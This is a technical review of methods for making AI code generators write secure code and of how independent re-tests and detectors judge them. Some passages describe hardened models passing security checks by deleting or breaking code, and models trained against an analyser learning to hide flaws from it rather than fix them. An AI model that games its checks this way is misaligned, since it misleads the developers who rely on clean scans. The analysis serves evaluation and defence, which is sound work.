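Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Activation steering changes these numbers, called activations, during generation. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) uses it to move activations in a direction associated with secure code.

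They find the direction with 50 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python programs. A prompt shows both versions of a program, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, and asks the model to choose one. The researchers append the letter of the secure version and record the activations at that letter, then do the same with the letter of the insecure version. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction v for a layer:

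```
v    =  mean(activations, secure letter)  −  mean(activations, insecure letter)

new activations  =  activations  +  α · v
```

Because the secure program is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B), the effect of the letter largely cancels out. In an invented example with two-number activations, the secure average is (0.8, 0.3) and the insecure average is (0.2, 0.4). The direction is their difference, (0.6, −0.1), and with α = 1, activations of (0.1, 0.5) become (0.7, 0.4).

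Wendlinger and colleagues added v in a single layer, at every token of the prompt and of the new code. They picked the layer where this most often changed the model's choice between (A) and (B). For most models this was layer 12 or 13, a little before the middle. In one test on Llama 3.1, steering towards security produced a database query with `?` placeholders, which are another way to write a parameterised query. Steering in the opposite direction produced a query built by joining strings.

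According to the paper, models are often "aware" of a vulnerability while they write it. The evidence is that activations for insecure code, such as a call to the outdated MD5 function, point away from the security direction. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that later layers use it to select a token.

Steering raised secure-pass@1 on CodeGuard+ for all six models tested, by 1 to 7.5 points and by 4 on average. Larger values of α made more programs count as secure but fewer of them work. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper also allows a direct comparison with other methods:

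| Llama 3.1 8B | Works and is secure, CodeGuard+ | Works and is secure, CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.7% | 13.6% |
| Comment asking for secure code | 46.2% | 13.0% |
| Steering | 52.9% | 16.8% |
| Constrained decoding | 59.2% | 15.9% |
| Constrained decoding and steering | 61.6% | 17.4% |

Constrained decoding did much better than steering on CodeGuard+, for which Fu and colleagues had written the phrases separately for each prompt, but it had no lead on CWEval. The pattern was the same for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, although combining the two methods did slightly worse on CWEval than steering alone.

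Steering with a single general direction can also raise average security while some flaws remain in every program. On CodeGuard+, all of steered Llama's programs were secure for HTTP header injection (CWE-113) and injection into Python's `eval` (CWE-95). None were secure for log injection (CWE-117) or another type of code injection (CWE-94), although nearly all the log injection programs worked. These counts have no unsteered comparison, so they do not show how much steering changed the outcome for each type. The log injection failures match Veracode's results.

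Activations can also partly distinguish flaw types. A simple classifier scored 0.72 out of 1 at its best layer on insecure programs from four groups, including memory errors and missing input checks. A separate direction for log injection might therefore work where the general one fails, but Wendlinger and colleagues did not steer with such directions.

### Security prompts

Asking for secure code in the prompt is the simplest method and can be used with any model, but how well it works depends on the model and the prompt. With older models that only continue code, a security comment can make the results worse. When Wendlinger and colleagues put such a comment before the code, StarCoder2-7B's secure-pass@1 fell from 45.5% to 13.7%. The models often wrote more comments instead of code.

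Measuring only single attempts can also miss an improvement. With the comment, the share of CodeLlama-7B's single attempts at CWEval that were both working and secure fell from 19% to 13%, but the chance of at least one such program in ten attempts rose from 39% to 51%. The increase helps only developers who can tell which of the ten programs is secure.

Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested whether more detailed instructions help with cryptography, where one bad choice can undo the protection. They wrote three prompts for each of 150 Python tasks. The insecure prompt contains bad but plausible advice, such as switching off certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral prompt asks for production-ready code. The secure prompt names good practices to follow and known mistakes to avoid. Seven models answered each prompt five times, and GPT-4o looked for 58 types of flaw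 in the code. The table gives the share of programs with at least one:

| Model | Secure prompt | Neutral prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 72.8% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 73.3% | 76.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7% | 73.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 85.7% | 77.9% |
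| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| All seven | 71.7% | 74.2% | 76.9% |

Detailed security instructions lowered the overall flaw rate by only 2.5 points compared with the neutral prompt. Manolov and colleagues found that the secure prompts often removed the flaw they named, while the code kept other flaws that the prompt did not mention. An invented example shows how this can happen:

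```python
iv = os.urandom(16)
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
return iv + cipher.encrypt(pad(message, 16))
```

The initialisation vector (`iv`) should be new and unpredictable for each message, because a fixed one lets an attacker see when two messages start the same way. This code generates a random one, which a secure prompt might require. But it doesn't authenticate the encrypted message, so the recipient can't check whether someone has altered it. Authentication failures were the most common flaws across all seven models.

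The absolute rates in CIPHER are probably high because its judge was strict. GPT-4o was given only the code, with instructions to flag missing authentication, and a single finding of any type made a program count as flawed. Human reviewers checked 210 programs and found that about 86% of the judge's verdicts were correct. The measure also doesn't capture partial progress, since a program that goes from two flaws to one still counts as flawed. GPT-5.1 Codex did better with bad advice than with good advice, which is harder to explain. Secure prompts may lead to longer programs, which have more places for the judge to find a flaw.

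### Guidance for the task at hand

CIPHER's result seems to conflict with the large gain Xu and colleagues achieved on CyberNative by naming the CWEs relevant to each task. Different ways of counting flaws may explain part of the difference. CIPHER checks for any of 58 flaw types, while CWEval, where Xu and colleagues had a smaller gain, checks each program only for the weakness its task targets. A prompt that removes that weakness but leaves another flaw can therefore succeed on CWEval and fail on CIPHER.

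With BRACE, the method that Xu and colleagues use, the developer does not need to know which flaws are likely, because a separate language model, the selector, reads the task and lists CWEs that could arise. BRACE discards any CWE numbers that do not exist, looks up the standard description and recommended defences for the rest, and adds them to the prompt. The selector never sees a reference solution or the benchmark's own CWE label. BRACE produced 91% safe answers, compared with 55% from letting a model write a draft and then find and repair its own flaws.

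Other methods retrieve guidance from a collection. RESCUE finds secure code similar to the task and places it in the prompt as an example. CodeGuarder searches a large collection of known vulnerabilities and ranks the results before using them. Each can help only with flaws that its collection covers, and even a relevant example may not help, as the earlier test with patched functions showed. PromSec instead analyses the generated code and rewrites the prompt until the number of flaws falls below a target, which takes several rounds for every task.

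### Cost, access and coverage

| Method | Extra work per program | Access needed | Flaw types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | 25 beams, and new attempts when phrases are missing | Token probabilities and control of the search | Those for which someone has written phrases |
| Co-decoding | A second model at every token | Token probabilities and matching tokens | Mainly those in the small model's training data |
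| Activation steering | One addition per token | Internal activations | Broad, but with no effect guaranteed for any one type |
| General security prompt | A few more tokens | Text only | Whatever the model associates with secure code |
| BRACE | One selector call per task, which can be reused, and a longer prompt | Text only | Those the selector predicts |
| Retrieved examples | A search and a longer prompt | Text only | Those in the collection |

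Of the methods that change how a model generates code, steering needs the fewest resources, but the developer must be able to modify the model's internal values. For a commercial model behind a text interface, prompts and retrieved guidance are usually the only options. BRACE currently has the strongest results among these options, but its selector has to predict the flaw from the task description alone. This is feasible when the task is to store a password or query a database. It would be much harder for the Vyper compiler flaw described earlier, because security depended on the order of two steps and a short description of the feature would not indicate the danger.

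## Whether the hardening gains survive stricter tests

The case for hardening rests on results like SVEN's. Its secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, while the model's HumanEval score barely changed. He and Vechev measured the security rate and the HumanEval score on different prompts, and they used only CodeQL to judge security. SafeCoder's evaluation had the same design. For such results to show that hardening works, CodeQL must detect the flaws in the generated code, and the secure programs must also do what the prompt asked.

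### Flaws the analyser does not see

Dai and colleagues ran the broadest re-test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, accepted at a 2026 software engineering conference. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and the prompt-rewriting method PromSec to open models such as CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. PromSec needs only a text interface, so they also tried it on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. The models wrote Python programs for 1,140 general tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,201 tasks from SecCodePLT, for which a language model wrote extra functional tests. Three analysers then checked the same programs that the functional tests had run.

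CodeQL passed nearly all the programs on both sets of tasks, hardened or not, which left little room for it to show an improvement. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench, its pass rate was 99% with and without PromSec, while with PromSec Bearer's pass rate rose from 64% to 73% and Bandit's from 75% to 85%. Whether a method appeared to help at all could also depend on the analyser. Bandit's results showed Mistral-7B's programs becoming less secure with SVEN, SafeCoder and constrained decoding, while Bearer's showed a decline only with constrained decoding.

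Dai and colleagues give the backup-script program described earlier as an example of a flaw that CodeQL missed, even with GitHub's extended rules for command injection. Whether that program is vulnerable depends on who can choose the script, so their manual check is stronger evidence that CodeQL misses flaws. In that check, CodeQL found 2 of 21 vulnerable programs.

A comparison of a model before and after hardening is still valid if CodeQL misses the same share of flaws in both versions. It fails if the hardening method teaches the model to avoid only the flaws that CodeQL can detect. SafeCoder runs this risk because it used CodeQL both to select new training examples and to score the results. Dai and colleagues inspected 20 programs that SafeCoder had apparently turned from insecure to secure, and 5 still contained a flaw that all three analysers had missed. This shows that the risk is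 real, although the sample is small and comes from one model.

### Security gained by breaking the code

Fu and colleagues re-tested SVEN on the 91 prompts of CodeGuard+, which checks each program with both functional tests and two analysers. SVEN scored 71.91% on the security rate that its developers had used, but only 29.14% on secure-pass@1.

One of SVEN's programs shows how the two scores can differ so much. The prompt asks for a web handler that deletes an e-mail address from a database, and SVEN wrote this query:

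```python
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

The query is safely parameterised, but it deletes nothing because the model left out the rest of the command. On this prompt, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 74 points lower than that of CodeGen, the same model without hardening. On a prompt about cross-site scripting, SVEN raised the security rate from 23% to 100% but lowered secure-pass@1 from 18% to 4%.

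Across all 91 prompts, though, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was about 3 points higher than CodeGen's 26.07%, compared with a gain of 18 points on the security rate. Switching the unhardened model from nucleus sampling to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by more than twice as much as SVEN did. SVEN also made another defence, constrained decoding, less effective. With it, CodeGen reached 51% without SVEN's prefix but 46% with the prefix.

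The same trade-off is sharper in PromSec. When an analyser finds a flaw in a program, a separate network repairs the code, and the language model writes a new prompt based on the repaired version. The model then generates code from that prompt, and the cycle repeats until the analyser finds no flaws or a limit on the number of rounds is reached. An empty function would also end the cycle, because the analyser would find no flaws in it.

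The table shows SVEN's results on CodeGuard+ and PromSec's on BigCodeBench. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 49.9% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 43.0% | 29.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with PromSec | 31.7% | 24.5% | 7.2% |
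| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 37.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 46.2% | 35.6% | 10.6% |

With SVEN, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by 10 points. The share that were both secure and working rose by only 3 points, while the share that were broken rose by 7. PromSec roughly halved the share of working but insecure programs, but it also produced fewer programs that were both secure and working.

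Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the developer does with broken code. A developer who runs functional tests and asks again after each failure ends up with a working program, so the relevant measure is the share of working programs that are insecure. That share fell from 48% to 32% with SVEN, from 37% to 23% with PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and from 38% to 23% with PromSec on GPT-4o. The joint score does not show this benefit. However, comparing these shares assumes that another attempt can succeed. On a task where hardening breaks nearly every program, the developer may give up and turn the hardening off.

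Most of the other combinations that Dai and colleagues tried on BigCodeBench also lowered the joint score. On the open models, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all scored below the unhardened versions, and PromSec cut the joint scores of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by more than half. Constrained decoding helped CodeLlama and Mistral but hurt DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and StarCoder. On the SecCodePLT tasks, almost nothing improved, but GPT-4o solved only 9% of them even without hardening, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

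Their example of code made secure by ceasing to work is the file-path program mentioned earlier, which constrained decoding reduced to its imports and function header. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had written it, and they then examined all the programs from this model that had worked but were insecure, and that became secure but broken after hardening:

| Method | Insecure, working programs that became secure but broken | Of these, programs with the vulnerable code simply removed | Secure, working programs that broke |
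|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 47% | 75% | 59% |
| SafeCoder | 14% | 60% | 28% |
| Constrained decoding | 21% | 68% | 40% |
| PromSec | 43% | 92% | 70% |

Some of the remaining programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated. Dai and colleagues conclude that the methods gain security mainly by removing vulnerable code or writing irrelevant code. However, in their results all four methods broke a larger share of the programs with no detected flaw than of the vulnerable ones, so hardening seems to have damaged the model's general ability to program. Chance explains part of this breakage, since a model that has solved a task once will sometimes fail on a second attempt. Running the unhardened model twice would show how much is due to chance.

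Hardening occasionally introduced a flaw as well. For a task that copies a spreadsheet to a new file, Qwen2.5-Coder originally read the data and saved it with a spreadsheet library. With constrained decoding, it wrote this instead:

```python
os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')
```

This line passes both file names to the operating system as part of a command, so a destination such as `copy.xlsx; rm -r data` would also delete the `data` folder. On average, fewer than 1% of the secure, working programs on BigCodeBench became insecure while still working, compared with about 5% on SecCodePLT.

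### Two sets of figures from one evaluation

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues report the lowest scores in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026). They tested SVEN on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo, using CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. For each task, CodeSecEval includes a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that fails at least one security test (*Toward Secure Code Generation*, 2024).

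Tessa and colleagues also had CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o judge each program. They report a "consensus" score, which they define as the share of programs that pass all three judges and the unit tests:

| Method | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o | Unit tests | Reported consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 15.5% |

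The paper reports that 3.0% to 13.3% of code is both secure and working when judged by the unit tests alone, and 7.0% to 15.5% when judged by the consensus of all four checks. The consensus figures can't be right as defined, because a program that passes all four checks must also pass the unit tests, yet all three methods score higher on the consensus than on the unit tests.

The most likely explanation is that the consensus score leaves out the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus score is almost identical to GPT-4o's, as expected if GPT-4o was the strictest of the three judges and the unit tests did not count. The same match appears in the paper's results for altered prompts. The share of programs that were both secure and working is therefore at most 5.8% for SVEN, 3.0% for SafeCoder and 13.3% for PromSec. The paper also says SafeCoder fell from 54.6% by CodeQL's measure,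 but that figure is from Bandit, and the CodeQL figure is 64.8%.

Much of the remaining code did not run correctly. The tests classed 46% of SVEN's expected outputs, 37% of SafeCoder's and 60% of PromSec's as non-functional. SVEN and SafeCoder also produced no output for another 21% and 27%, respectively, which Tessa and colleagues count as failures.

Some of the failures were close to correct. When asked for a function called `create_private_key`, PromSec produced a short script that generated a secure, 2,048-bit RSA key and printed it. The script worked but failed the test because it did not define the function. PromSec rewrites the prompt in every round, so details like a function's name can get lost. A developer could fix this script in a minute, but it counts as non-functional, just like an empty function that would have to be written from scratch.

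Tessa and colleagues found that rewording the prompts or reversing the security advice in them generally made SVEN and SafeCoder less secure.

### Which objections hold

A low joint score is weak evidence against hardening unless it is compared with the same model's score before hardening. This matters most for the evaluation by Tessa and colleagues, whose joint results include no unhardened models. Even without SVEN, the CodeGen models solve only 7% to 19% of HumanEval's short tasks on the first attempt, so they would probably have done badly on CodeSecEval too. The results show that these hardened models are not safe to rely on and that CodeQL's scores are far too high, but they cannot show whether hardening made the models better or worse.

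In the re-test of SVEN, its advantage over CodeGen shrinks from 18 points to 3 when the programs also have to work. SVEN's score drops from 71.91% to 29.14%. *The Iceberg of Pitfalls*, a position paper by Tessa and colleagues, describes this drop as a collapse, but most of it comes from the change of metric, since CodeGen's score also drops, from 54% to 26%.

The objection does not apply to Dai and colleagues, who compared each method with the unhardened model. They report worse results for SVEN than Fu and colleagues do, probably because the tasks differ. Fu and colleagues used CodeGuard+, where every prompt invites a particular flaw, and 33 of the 91 prompts involve flaw types from SVEN's training data. SVEN's secure-pass@1 with beam sampling was 51% on those 33 prompts and 28% on the rest. Dai and colleagues used BigCodeBench, which consists of ordinary programming tasks, so hardening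 has less room to improve security and any loss of programming ability lowers the score. Developers who leave hardening on all day would mostly be doing ordinary tasks like these.

A second objection is that the tested models are small and old. This is true of nearly all of them, and the strongest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the results can't establish how hardening would affect a current commercial model. But the original evidence that SVEN and SafeCoder work comes from models of the same size and age, so discarding the critical results for this reason means discarding the favourable ones too. In the position paper, Tessa and colleagues warn against assuming that results from small models carry over to large ones.

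Hardening may hurt stronger models less. PromSec lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's joint score by 8 points but GPT-4o's by only 2, and GPT-4o's SAFE score, which gives partial credit for code that passes some of its tests, barely fell. Even so, PromSec did not improve GPT-4o on BigCodeBench by either measure. *RealSec-bench* (2026) tested five popular models on tasks from real repositories and found a similar trade-off for prompts. General security guidelines often led to code that failed to compile, and they did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities.

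The third objection, that newer methods improve the joint score, is the strongest. Compared with the unhardened models, DeepGuard raised secure-pass@1 by 11 points on average, SafeEdit by 6 and activation steering by 4. Naming the likely flaws in the prompt, as BRACE does, added 20 points on CWEval. These results show that hardening can do more than trade working code for secure code. They also suggest that researchers have taken the criticism seriously, since the SVEN and SafeCoder papers did not measure joint scores.

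However, each method's own developers reported these gains, often on a few dozen tasks, and the mixed results for constrained decoding are a reason for caution. Fu and colleagues reported that it raised secure-pass@1 for all six models they tested that had no security training. When Dai and colleagues tried it on other models and tasks, it helped two models and hurt two on BigCodeBench. Their test gave the method advance information about what to avoid, because they chose the required and forbidden phrases based on flaws that analysers had found in the unhardened model's code. But Fu and colleagues wrote their phrases by hand for each prompt, which probably made them more precise.

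Independent re-tests of the newer methods would show whether their gains hold up better than those of older methods. The re-tests could use CodeSecEval, which now has 255 Python tasks covering 77 CWEs, according to *Toward Secure Code Generation*. They would also need to include the unhardened models, and ordinary programming tasks to show whether hardening damages code that was already secure.

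## Insecure-code detectors in developer tools

Hardened models still write insecure code, so developers also need ways to catch flaws before the code ships. A detector examines code and warns of likely security flaws, using static analysis, a language model or both. Precision is the share of its warnings that point to a real flaw, and recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. A detector that flags every program has perfect recall, but its warnings don't help developers tell insecure code from secure code.

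### Where a detector can act

A detector that runs early has little code to analyze and little time. Running it later lets it analyze more code, but by then someone may have built on the flawed code.

| When it runs | What it can examine | What a warning usually leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Before a suggestion appears | An unfinished fragment | The tool replaces the suggestion |
| In the editor | The open file, often incomplete | The developer sees a mark beside the line |
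| While a coding agent works | The agent's changes and the project | The agent tries again |
| On a pull request | The whole proposed change | A reviewer sees a comment |
| Over a whole repository | All the code, old and new | The team gets a notification |

A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the main code. GitHub runs its code scanning on pull requests, on newly committed code and at regular intervals. The regular scans can find old flaws after the detector gains new rules.

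A detector can interrupt a model in the middle of a program. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* by running Semgrep after every line the model completed. When Semgrep raised a warning, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue. This method, called Steering, needed at most 1.9 times as many output tokens as normal generation, but with a fast model the repeated scans made it 3.4 to 9.6 times slower.

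### Three ways to find an SQL injection

Here are three versions of the database query from the first section:

```python
# A: joined inside the call
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + request.form["email"] + "'")

# B: joined in a separate function
def build(email):
    return "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"

cursor.execute(build(request.form["email"]))

# C: joined with a fixed address
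ADMIN = "admin@example.com"
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + ADMIN + "'")
```

A and B have the same vulnerability because a visitor controls the address. C is poor style, but no visitor can change what it sends to the database.

A simple pattern rule might flag any call to `execute` that contains a quoted string followed by a plus sign. It finds A, misses B and wrongly flags C. Bandit and Semgrep's basic rules work roughly like this. A more elaborate rule could also cover B, but someone has to think of that form first.

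CodeQL uses data-flow analysis, which relies on lists of places where outside data enters a program (sources) and dangerous operations (sinks). In B, the value goes from `request.form` into `build`, comes back as part of a string and reaches `execute`, so CodeQL can report it. In C, no outside value reaches the query. The method fails when a list is incomplete, for example if the addresses arrive through an unusual messaging library missing from the sources.

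A language model reads all three versions as text and can recognise, without a rule for any of them, that A and B are dangerous and that the address in C is fixed. But it may not trace every path, and it can overlook a flaw that a ten-line rule would catch. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave GitHub's review tool vulnerable code from open-source projects, and it frequently missed SQL injection, cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation. These are among the best-known flaws in web software, and pattern rules for them have existed for years. GitHub may have improved the tool since the study.

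Language models can also be misled by edits that don't change what code does. *SoK* reports that the accuracy of learned detectors often collapses after such edits, for instance when variables are renamed. Renaming variables should not affect data-flow analysis.

### GitHub's detectors

Copilot's vulnerability filter, introduced in 2023, checks code suggestions before they appear and replaces any it blocks with another suggestion. GitHub described it as a language model that approximates a static analyser and can assess incomplete code. It targets common vulnerable patterns, including hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and path injection. GitHub's announcement doesn't report the filter's precision or recall.

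GitHub's newer checks run later. In November 2023, GitHub (2023) previewed Autofix, which uses a language model to propose a repair for each CodeQL warning, at first only for JavaScript and TypeScript. A more independent version entered public preview in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), this version explores the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the original analysis to confirm that the warning has gone. It then opens a pull request for a person to review. It also handles warnings from other companies' scanners.

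Copilot's coding agent has scanned the code it writes since October 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). It runs CodeQL, checks newly added libraries against a list of known vulnerabilities and searches for exposed passwords and keys. Copilot's review tool also reviews the code. The agent tries to fix any problems before it asks for human review. These checks are free and on by default. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) explains how project administrators can switch off individual checks, for example if CodeQL takes too long.

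In June 2026, GitHub extended the automatic checks to other companies' coding agents, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Developers therefore get the same CodeQL analysis whichever of these agents they use on GitHub.

GitHub has also added a detector based on a language model, mainly for code that CodeQL does not handle well. GitHub says it should cover scripts and infrastructure definitions, for example. It has been in public preview since July 2026 and comments on pull requests, but *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) notes that the detector's findings are informational and do not block a merge.

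In GitHub's internal tests, this detector produced over 170,000 findings in 30 days, and 80% of developer feedback was positive, according to ThreatCluster's *GitHub Enhances Security with AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection*. The 80% figure depends on which developers responded and whether they judged the warnings correctly, so it doesn't measure precision. It also doesn't account for flaws that the detector missed.

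### Meta's Insecure Code Detector and CodeShield

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's Insecure Code Detector as 189 rules for 50 CWEs in eight languages. Some rules are plain text patterns, and others use Semgrep or a similar tool for C and C++. The detector flags insecure practices, such as a call to an unsafe copying function, whether or not an attacker could exploit them in that program.

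To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 50 model-written completions per language by hand. The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. But the completions came from the benchmark's test cases, which Meta had built from code that the same detector had flagged. Recall is probably lower on other code, because the sample was full of situations the rules already covered.

Precision would also be lower on ordinary code, even if the detector worked exactly as well. Suppose 30% of the labelled completions were insecure, which was the average rate in the benchmark. A recall of 79% and a precision of 96% then mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the secure ones. Now apply it to 10,000 functions of which 1% are insecure, roughly the share that Semgrep found in public Python code:

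```
real flaws found   =    100 × 0.79    =   79
false alarms       =  9,900 × 0.014   ≈  140
precision          =  79 / (79 + 140) ≈  36%
```

Nearly two out of three warnings would be false. A detector's precision is hard to interpret without knowing the flaw rate of the code it was tested on.

CodeShield uses the same kind of rules to check code as a model produces it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's wider set of safeguards, reports that Meta uses them in production. A quick scan of about 60 milliseconds is enough for around 90% of cases. Code that looks suspicious goes to a slower scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds more. This keeps the delay short. The slower scan can remove false alarms, but it never examines code that the quick scan passed, so any flaws there stay undetected.

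The paper reports 96% precision and 79% recall for CodeShield. These figures and the sample size per language match those for the 2023 detector, so they are probably the old measurements rather than a new test. *STELP* (2026), a paper by the makers of a competing tool, reports that CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious samples in a test set and allowed 93% of the harmless ones, while their own tool blocked every malicious sample. The 68% does not contradict the 79% recall, because deliberately malicious code differs from accidental flaws.

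In one of Meta's examples, an agent has to write a feature that lets a website's staff filter users by e-mail domain. It copies a popular online answer that concatenates the domain into an SQL query. CodeShield rejects the change, and the agent revises it until it passes. The paper concludes that unsafe code "never lands", but CodeShield's recall of 79% does not support this. If an agent wrote three different insecure versions and CodeShield had an independent 21% chance of missing each, at least one would get through about half the time (1 − 0.79³). The real risk should be lower, because an agent that understands the warning will usually switch to a parameterised query.

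### What an independent test found

Lunghi and colleagues measured how well Semgrep and Bandit find insecure code written by three open models. They used security tests, real attacks or a language-model judge to decide which programs were insecure. The table covers only working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. Its counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

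| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 215 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 4% |
| BaxBench, Python tasks | 166 | 68 | 57 | 22 | 39% | 32% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 96 | 189 | 90 | 48% | 94% |

The analysers missed 206 of 215 insecure programs in SecEvalPlus, a part of CodeSecEval in which many flaws have no recognisable pattern. Their recall was high on RiskyPy, as expected, because it contains only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had already flagged a model's solution. They flagged nine in ten working programs on RiskyPy, whether or not the programs were secure.

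On BaxBench, warnings did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. Of the flagged programs, 39% were exploitable, compared with 41% of all working programs. Warnings were somewhat more informative for Qwen2.5-72B, where 68% of flagged programs were exploitable, compared with 61% of all working programs.

These precision figures may be too low. BaxBench counts a program as secure if every prepared attack fails, so some apparent false alarms may be real flaws that nobody tried to exploit. A language model judged the RiskyPy programs, and two human experts who labelled 50 of them agreed on only 33. Even so, the figures are far below Meta's 96%. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions of a flaw, since Meta counts risky practices and Lunghi and colleagues count programs that are insecure in context.

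False alarms affect developers and coding agents differently. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers tended to ignore analysers that raised too many false alarms. There is little current evidence on how often developers act on warnings about model-written code, and *SoK* found that researchers rarely measure false alarms.

Models tend to follow warnings even when the warnings are wrong. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container by listening on the address `0.0.0.0`, which Semgrep warns against. The prompt told the models to put the task before the warning, but they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases, usually leaving the application unreachable. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the testers could exploit fell from 32% to 22%, because attacks fail when an application is unreachable. The share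 that worked and withstood the attacks also fell, from 39% to 29%.

Warnings were most useful when the fix was local, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one. The two Qwen models often broke the program when a fix required reorganising it.

### How layers of defence combine

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are flawed. An analyser can see 30 of the flaws but not the other 10. Developers can use it as a training signal, as a scanner for finished code or as both. Assume for now that training removes every flaw the analyser can see and changes nothing else, and that developers correctly fix everything a scanner reports:

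| Defence | Flawed programs left | Warnings from the analyser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 |
| Scanning with the analyser | 10 | 0 after the fixes |
| Training against the analyser | 10 | 0 |
| Training, then scanning with the same analyser | 10 | 0 |
| Training, then scanning with an independent detector that finds 75% of flaws | 2.5 | 0 |

The second use of the same analyser removes nothing, because all ten remaining flaws are ones it cannot see. It also reports a flaw rate of zero when the true rate is 10%. In general, for two detectors:

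```
share left  =  flaw rate × P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

same analyser:          40% × 0.25 × 1     =  10%
independent detector:   40% × 0.25 × 0.25  =  2.5%
```

The last factor is the chance that the second detector misses a flaw that the first missed. This equals the second detector's ordinary miss rate if the two are independent, and 1 if they are copies of the same detector. Most real pairs fall between these values, so their combined recall cannot be calculated from their separate recall figures alone.

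Real training is less thorough than the example assumes. If it left six of the 30 visible flaws, 16 flawed programs would remain, and scanning with the same analyser would still catch those six. The scan would also cover code that people wrote. Using the same analyser for training and scanning is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody treats a clean scan as independent confirmation that the code is secure.

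Training could also turn visible flaws into hidden ones. If the model learned to rewrite five of the 30 so that the analyser no longer recognised them, 15 flawed programs would remain and the analyser would still report none. Lunghi and colleagues found that warnings and security can diverge widely when an analyser guides generation, though they did not train their models. In 12 comparisons with normal generation on RiskyPy, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all of them, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two.

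With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 10% to 57%, while the share that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share that worked and had no warnings rose from 19% to 44%, but the share that worked and were secure fell from 35% to 31%. The researchers suggest that some vulnerabilities remained but became less visible. False alarms are at least as likely an explanation, since removing a warning from a secure program doesn't make it more secure.

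GitHub's agentic Autofix has a similar weakness, because it checks each repair with CodeQL, the same analysis that raised the warning. A change that hid the flaw from CodeQL without fixing it would pass this check, and the pull request's reviewer would have to catch it.

Scanners from different suppliers are not necessarily independent. Lunghi and colleagues point out that Semgrep and Bandit, which have different makers, share rules for several common flaws, including unsafe use of `pickle` and `eval`. On RiskyPy, the numbers of programs the two tools flagged rose and fell together, even when only one of the tools had guided the model. An exploit test or data-flow analysis is more likely to catch what a pattern rule has missed.

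### When one model reviews another's code

A language model looks like a good second detector alongside a pattern rule because the two work so differently. It is less clear whether a second language model adds much to the first. *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 15 known vulnerabilities in C code from four open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three smaller open models. Each model saw the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code separately, under several prompts, and had to decide whether each version was vulnerable and explain why.

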